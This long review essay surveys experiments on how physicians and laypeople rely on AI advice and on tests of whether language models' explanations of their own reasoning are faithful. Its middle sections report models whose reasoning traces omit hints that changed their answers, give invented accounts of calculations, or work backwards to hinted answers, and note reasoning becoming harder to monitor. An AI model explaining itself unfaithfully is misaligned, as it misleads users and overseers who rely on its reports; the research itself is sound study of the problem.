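Practising specialists may be better than students at keeping their right answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions with help from CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines and a textbook before answering. After giving their own answer to each question, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

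The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and dropped 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues also report the two measures of appropriate reliance from Schemmer's group. Physicians switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they began wrong and CORA was right. They kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they began right and CORA was wrong, giving it up in 17 of 48 cases.

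These counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about 5 percentage points higher by copying all of its answers. They avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors but were wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right. In most of those 67 cases, they under-relied on CORA, keeping the wrong answer they had started with.

The rate at which they kept or changed their answers depended heavily on the citations.

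| | A cited passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No cited passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong and adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Began right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% when they didn't. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

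The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources more generously. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't show whether citations increased over-reliance overall. Some physicians may have avoided a mistake because a passage plainly failed to support the answer. In Kim's experiment, which assigned links at random, links made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from taking a second look.

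### Skin photographs shown to family doctors and laypeople

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures, taken from the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

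The laypeople looked at photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI diagnosed 10 of the 12 photographs correctly. Some people saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

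The AI raised laypeople's overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Its effect was larger when it included a written explanation, both when it improved accuracy and when it reduced it.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
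| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the diagnosis and confidence alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times out of six, they raised accuracy by an average of about 2.9 points. They would lower average accuracy if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. The extra harm from wrong advice was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy between the four formats were not.

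Many explanations of wrong diagnoses mentioned features that were partly visible. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. A layperson who looked back at the photograph could see some asymmetry and take that as confirmation. Xu and colleagues suggest that such explanations can change how people see an ambiguous picture.

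### Whether the family doctors resisted wrong advice

The primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph, and could enter up to three diagnoses. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and had it anywhere on their list 16.1% of the time. With help from an AI that was right in about 79% of cases, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%.

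Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training and were resilient to the AI's mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes an effect that shrinks sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

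The result is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because wrong advice can lower accuracy only where people would otherwise have been right. Laypeople lost about three-tenths of their roughly 70% accuracy when they were given written explanations of wrong diagnoses. The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only about 3.5 percentage points, which the experiment could easily have missed, since each physician saw only two or three wrong diagnoses from the AI. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, although this counts as over-reliance under the broader definition.

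The physicians may also have been slow to accept any advice. If they had copied the AI's diagnosis every time, they would have put the right one first in about 79% of cases instead of 33%. Their accuracy rose more when all three of their diagnoses were counted, which suggests that many entered the AI's answer second or third. That may be a reasonable way to record a possibility to investigate, but some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice could then be a reluctance to put any of the AI's answers first.

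Xu and colleagues gave the medical students and the physicians the same task, so the students are a better comparison group for the physicians than the laypeople are. The researchers called a participant "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

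This measure also doesn't distinguish deference from a lack of knowledge. The AI got two or three cases wrong, and someone who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of missing all of them. Part of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect how often each group knew the answer rather than how readily they accepted advice.

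Written explanations were also less useful to the physicians than to the laypeople. They raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis and confidence alone, although this difference could be due to chance. The explanations did help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI.

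The physicians' resistance to the AI may also depend on making their own diagnosis first. Among those who saw written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. The order had no clear effect on physicians' final accuracy.

### Experts and beginners compared

In all of these experiments, people did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

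| Participants and task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, melanoma or harmless mole | 69.7% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Medical students, choice of drug, with explanations | 61.7% | about 71% | 73.4% |
| Primary care physicians, first diagnosis from a photograph | 11.5% | about 33% | about 79% |
| Dermatology physicians, multiple-choice questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

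The 71% figure for medical students is the average number of points they put on the right drug, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The AI was also more accurate than the participants in every row. An expert who is more accurate than the AI would lose more by deferring to it and gain more by checking its answers.

Experience did not remove the tendency to give up right answers. Chanda's physicians kept their right answer against CORA's wrong one about 65% of the time, while Khanna's students moved most of their points away from the right drug. Expertise may protect people, but the difference could also reflect the studies' different questions, assistants, and ways of measuring responses.

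Explanations may be more useful to specialists, who can check them against the patient or the picture. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose melanoma using an AI's predictions, with and without explanations. The average of the dermatologists' accuracy on melanomas and on harmless cases was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The paper also cites a study in which heat maps led radiologists to defer more quickly to an AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

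A better test of the effect of expertise would give specialists and beginners the same cases, chosen so that both groups were often right without advice, and count how often each group switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Xu's comparison of physicians with medical students comes closest, but the physicians gave too few right answers on their own to measure how often wrong advice changed them.

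## Tests of whether a model's account of its own workings is true

Whether a model's explanation of its own workings is faithful depends on calculations inside the model, which users can't see. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare these explanations with the model's behaviour or its internal calculations.

A language model's explanation of its own answer may not be true, because the explanation is also generated text. The model performs a huge number of calculations to produce a reply roughly a word at a time. If the user then asks why it gave that answer, the same process produces the explanation, and nothing guarantees that the explanation reports the calculations behind the answer. The model has learned from human writing how people justify such answers, and could produce a convincing justification from that alone. The explanation can also be true, since some results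 of the earlier calculations remain available while the model generates it. Even a good explanation leaves things out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's inner workings, so how faithfully they describe those workings is a matter of degree.

### Hints that change an answer

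One way to test a model's explanation is to influence its answer and see whether the explanation mentions the influence. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased prompts towards one answer, for example with a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. These cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

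People can run this test without looking inside the model. If a model reliably gives one answer without a hint and another with it, the hint caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out a cause. The woman on warfarin gave this kind of hint when she typed "These two don't mix, do they?"

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the same design to reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including some placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

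These percentages cover only the cases where a hint changed the answer. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer on 20 of 100 questions, and the trace mentions the hint on 5 of those 20. The model scores 25%, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of its explanations are false, because the score leaves out the 80 questions where the hint made no visible difference.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. When a hint changed its answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the 12 models, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

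Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. Young found that the models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that tested their tendency to agree with a suggestion. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All such rates are approximate because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

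Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are much shorter than traces and leave out most of what the traces contain. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

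### Omission and invention

A trace that doesn't mention a hint may still contain reasoning that helped to produce the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by taking sentences from such traces and adding them to the same question without the hint. The more of the trace the researchers added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in these traces, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

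On this view, the trace is a biased argument that does affect the answer. It still misleads a reader who thinks the model considered the question without outside influence. But calling the hint the cause may be too simple, since the hint worked partly through the reasoning the reader can see.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. Its experimental results depended heavily on the model. When the researchers hid a hint in the metadata, the written reasoning of Qwen-3-32B, a model from Alibaba, seemed to reduce the hint's influence. But two larger models, including Qwen-3-32B, often scored as unfaithful when the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

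Whether an omission from a model's account matters depends on why someone is reading it. A student checking a proof may need only valid steps, while a developer looking for signs of misbehaviour needs to know what the model left out. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can also look inside the model for the calculation it performed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers identified patterns of internal activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced their effects on one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit must be 5, the answer is 95.

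When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the units and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

The reply gave a false account of how the model got its answer, but it explained well why the answer was right, and a child who followed it would get 95. It could still mislead someone about the mistakes the model is likely to make. A person who carries correctly will get long sums right, but a model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could be wrong by exactly ten if the estimate is too far off.

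Some of the model's other explanations were true. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no evidence of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to the hinted number. The written working would look confident to a user in all three cases.

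Anthropic states that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be artefacts of the tools. Failing to find a calculation is therefore weaker evidence against the model's explanation than finding one that contradicts it. A person also needs several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, so checking everyday conversations this way is impractical.

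### Predicting a model's next answer

Tests with hints work only if the hints change the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hints change answers less often as models improve, which leaves fewer cases to study. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

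Their test has four steps:

1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. For example, it might predict that the patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers choose another case from the same dataset that differs slightly, for example in the patient's age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the first model's answer and the new case. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
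4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If the explanation reveals what the decision depended on, the predictor should be right more often with it. The researchers measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

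For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. The gain is the proportion by which the explanations reduced errors, (0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250), or about 0.347. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean the explanations made no difference, and a negative gain would mean they made prediction worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They used five models as predictors, four of which were also among the 18. Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, by 11% to 37%.

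| Model | Predictions right without explanation | Predictions right with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest level of capability, larger models did not consistently give more useful ones. The highest gain, 36.5%, came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google.

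Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' habit of expecting the answer to change when it didn't, which they often did without an explanation. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2% when it had an explanation. Predictors that were better to begin with gained less. Averaged over the models they were predicting, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2% and Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, normalised gains of about 23% and 34%. All the predictors were models, so the results don't show how much a person would gain.

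### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before seeing the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

In one example, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation would lead a reader to expect it to continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

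If both answers were stable, the stated principle can't have determined them, and a preference for sparing the women would fit them better. But each model answered each case only once, and a model can give different answers to the same question. To measure the overall effect of this inconsistency, the researchers ran two other models repeatedly. A predictor that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the model's explanations. Inconsistent answers therefore explain only a minority of the shortfall.

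Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For every Gemma 3 model, the explanations of moral choices made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

The wider results give little support to the idea, which the car example might suggest, that models hide their attitudes to sex or race. In the income cases, changing a person's sex, race or age made highly misleading explanations hardly any more likely. In the breast cancer cases, such explanations were 1.83 times as common when the new case differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think most failures occur because it is hard to describe how the model uses complicated information.

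### Prediction and cause

An explanation can help someone predict a model's behaviour even if it is wrong about the cause. A person who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would predict that it would answer 47 + 38 with 85. The prediction would probably be right, although the belief is false. To expose the error, a tester would need sums on which carrying the 1 and the model's real method give different answers.

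Features that often occur together cause a similar problem. Suppose a model bases its diagnosis on a patient's age but explains it by the patient's cholesterol. If the next patient is younger and also has lower cholesterol, the false explanation leads to the right prediction. Changing only cholesterol would reveal the mistake. Mayne and colleagues let up to two features change at once, both to test how features work in combination and to use real cases, which are more natural than artificial ones. This makes it harder for the test to isolate a cause.

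A true explanation can also fail to help with prediction. Mayne and colleagues describe an example from earlier work in which a model correctly reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The predictor must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor knows that the model compares weights, but also needs to know what weight the model assigns to the bill.

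*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness causally. The researchers insert something into a question, then record whether it changes the model's decision and whether the explanation mentions it. An explanation is faithful if it mentions the insertion if and only if the insertion changed the decision. Across many questions, they can measure faithfulness as the correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation.

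Suppose 40 of 100 insertions change a model's decision. Its explanations mention 30 of those 40, and also 15 of the 60 that had no effect. The correlation between changing the decision and being mentioned is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The model would score 75% on the usual test with hints, which ignores the 15 false mentions. A model that mentioned every hint would score 100% on that test, even though its explanations wouldn't show which hints affected its decisions.

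To help separate how well an explanation predicts a model's behavior from whether it describes the cause, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The outside model could not observe how the original had reached its answer, so any help its explanation gave in predicting the original's behavior must have come from other information.

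| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from outside models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations from outside models produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the predictive value doesn't require knowledge of the original model's workings. A capable model can explain why a list of symptoms might point to heart disease, and the original model's answer will often depend on the same facts.

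The models' own explanations were still better in every family, even when the outside models were stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that the employee had joined recently, while Claude's gave several reasons, including low pay. When the researchers increased the employee's length of service and education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

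Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write reasoning traces, so it can't come only from rereading a trace. But a model could have this advantage without inspecting any particular decision. Training that makes a model weigh length of service heavily may also make it write about length of service, so its explanations would fit its behaviour better than another model's would.

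An explanation that helps the woman on warfarin predict that the chatbot would answer differently about another painkiller is useful to her whether or not it describes the computation. But she can't learn from it whether her wording influenced the answer, because the test changed the facts of each case and not how the question was worded. Mayne and colleagues also note that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A good average score under those conditions doesn't guarantee that a model with such an incentive would explain itself truthfully.

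### Training models to describe themselves

If ordinary training doesn't teach models to report their own workings, developers could train them to do so directly. Li, Guo and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026). They ran experiments on a model to find what affected its output, then trained a copy of it to state the results in words.

In one task, researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They compared its answers with and without the hint, and chose the questions so that the hint changed about half of the answers. A copy of the model learned to state whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

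| Model describing Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint, fully correct | Effect of changing internal activity, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without the training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint mattered only 8.6% of the time. The last column of the table covers a harder task. The researchers took the model's internal activity from one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", and inserted it while the model was completing "Paris is the capital of". The copy had to state whether this would change the answer from France, and to what.

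Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, received the same training but described Qwen3-8B less accurately than Qwen3-8B's own copy did. Li and colleagues conclude that models have an advantage in describing themselves. This comparison is more direct evidence than the prediction results because the copy had to state the effect of a known intervention. But similarity may again explain part of the advantage, since they also found that an explainer did better when its internal activity resembled that of the model it was describing.

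The trained copy described the original model, not itself after training. It learned to answer certain kinds of question in a fixed format, which is much easier than explaining why a chatbot gave a particular piece of medical advice. It was wrong about the hint roughly one time in six. Li and colleagues warn that better self-explanations could lead users to overestimate how trustworthy a model is, and they say people should check these explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

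### Objections to the tests

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. They mainly criticise tests that alter a model's input, for example by deleting a word that the explanation cites, and then check whether the answer changes.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. If an answer changes after a researcher deletes a word, the word may not be the reason. Tests should therefore repeat each question and measure how much the answers vary when nothing meaningful in the question has changed.

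They also object to the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. Suppose a model judges the review "an excellent, moving film" to be positive and cites the word "excellent". Deleting that word leaves "a moving film", which is still positive. The explanation may have been true, because either word was enough. A model may also answer from what it learned in training, regardless of the input, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an explanation citing the input would then be unfaithful. Deleting the word doesn't show which of these happened.

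They exclude tests based on prediction from their criticism, so it doesn't directly address Mayne's measure. Some of it would still apply, since those tests also compare answers to similar inputs. Mayne and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using real cases and estimating the effect of unstable answers for two models. They also tried three versions of the instructions on Qwen3-32B, and its gain stayed between 26% and 30%.

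Herrewijnen and colleagues have less support for their claim that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. Models have a small advantage in explaining themselves in Mayne's results, and a larger one after Li's training. Neither result proves that a model can inspect its own decisions, but both make that possibility harder to rule out.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations of their decisions were fluent but only weakly faithful. Methods that probe a model from outside were substantially more reliable, though much more expensive. Faithfulness was sometimes lower when the model's answer was wrong, which is when users most need a true account of the error.

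Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a model's explanation of its own decision as an argument to evaluate, not as a record of how the model decided. This works when someone can check the argument independently, but less well when they need to know what caused the decision. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's address but its explanation cites a low income, the applicant could confirm that their income is low, find a better-paid job and still be rejected because of their address.

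## Experiments with people who read a model's reasoning

Mayne's tests measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers. People may respond differently to the same text, and they usually can't check it. Many chatbots now display some reasoning with their answers. DeepSeek-R1 shows its full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. Several recent experiments have tested how readers respond to this text.

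### Science problems that readers could not solve

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not work out the answer themselves. The problems were in maths, physics and chemistry, and came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw an AI's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

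The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25, which saw different text with the answers:

- no explanation
- the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, the model that had answered the problems
- a summary of that trace
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave arguments for and against the answer

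Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judges to be right. If someone accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, their false trust is 40%. This differs from the share of wrong answers that a person accepts. If four of eight answers are wrong, someone who accepts all eight has accepted 100% of the wrong answers, but their false trust is 50%.

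| Text shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

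Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that both increased false trust. The second claim contradicts their figures, which show that false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. They attribute this to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but random assignment should have made the five groups about equally knowledgeable.

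The first claim fits the one-sided explanation better than the trace. Compared with no explanation, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. The paper's precision and recall figures imply slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers: about 53% with no explanation, 55% with the trace, 59% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with the two-sided one. On either set of figures, the trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the two-sided explanation did.

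People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the trace. If an advisor were right 90% of the time and people responded the same way, they would judge about 72% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. Arguments against an answer are therefore most useful when errors are common or serious.

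These arguments can also be hard to use. The argument against one correct answer to a calculus problem listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result. DeepSeek-R1 had made none of them, but a reader who couldn't do the calculus had no easy way to know that.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so each acceptance rate has a standard error of at least 5 points. The difference between 54% and 47% could easily be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. The rise in acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% is less likely to be due to chance.

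Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided explanation and 56.5% of the time for the trace, even though only the trace came from DeepSeek-R1, the model that had answered the question. The one-sided explanation was more plausible, but DeepSeek V3 had written it afterwards from only the question and DeepSeek-R1's answer, so it couldn't have reported how DeepSeek-R1 reached that answer.

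### Reasoning from an AI that lacks a fact

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied people who sometimes knew more than the AI, unlike the readers in the science problems. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict which candidates a company would hire, using ten past decisions as a guide. Participants decided alone first, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision at either stage.

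For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which affected the outcome more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, person knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
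|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three reasons | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues report that the rise in agreement from 88.7% to 90.7% made people slightly more accurate. They had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people with the same information, so the rise is not worrying in itself.

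The rise from 77.3% to 81.7% matters more because these people had an extra rating, for personality fit, that should have made them more accurate than the AI. They had already used that rating to make a decision. The AI's reasoning was based on education and experience and could not account for personality fit, the most important fact, but people who read it were still more likely to end up agreeing with the AI. Similarly, if the woman on warfarin had a stomach ulcer she hadn't mentioned, a careful explanation of how a drug affects most people might persuade her without making the advice any safer for her.

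People still used what they knew. In all three groups, they agreed with the AI less often in the second half, and their accuracy rose by at least 15 points. The groups that saw reasoning gained less, but they didn't necessarily end up less accurate, because reasoning had already slightly raised their accuracy in the first half and left less room for improvement.

Participants also did not see the AI's original reasoning. The researchers had a model rewrite it as three reasons supporting the final decision, in the first person and as if the AI were working through the problem. For the short version, they extracted one line of reasoning and told the model to make the decision in it unambiguous. This rewriting would have removed most doubts and arguments against the decision. The experiment therefore tested something close to Palod's one-sided explanation, presented as a train of thought. The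 result may apply to the many products that also show shortened reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about full traces in which a model doubts itself or changes direction.

### Finding flaws in an argument

A reader who looks for mistakes in a model's reasoning might avoid being persuaded by it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people find mistakes that researchers have planted. Each of 800 people saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some people saw sound reasoning. For others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

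People first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in similar judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
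| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who missed a planted flaw on average rated their agreement with the verdict 4.08 and their trust 3.12, close to the ratings for sound reasoning. People who reported an error averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Those who agreed with the verdict were therefore more likely to have missed a flaw.

This could mean that people stop examining an argument once they like its conclusion, or that people who find a flaw become less willing to accept the conclusion, which is often sensible. The second explanation is plausible because everyone looked for errors before rating their agreement. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that agreement makes people less attentive. Even after missing a flaw, people rated their trust below the midpoint of the scale, which means few of them can have trusted the system completely.

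Confident wording also made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as the number of real flaws people caught. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

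Missing steps were the hardest flaw to find, although some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. The researchers also found that omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning that six current models produced without planted errors. Readers have even less chance of noticing when a trace leaves out a hint that changed the answer, because the trace can still be a complete and valid argument. In Park's experiment, readers could compare the reasoning with the picture.

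### Recognising a false explanation

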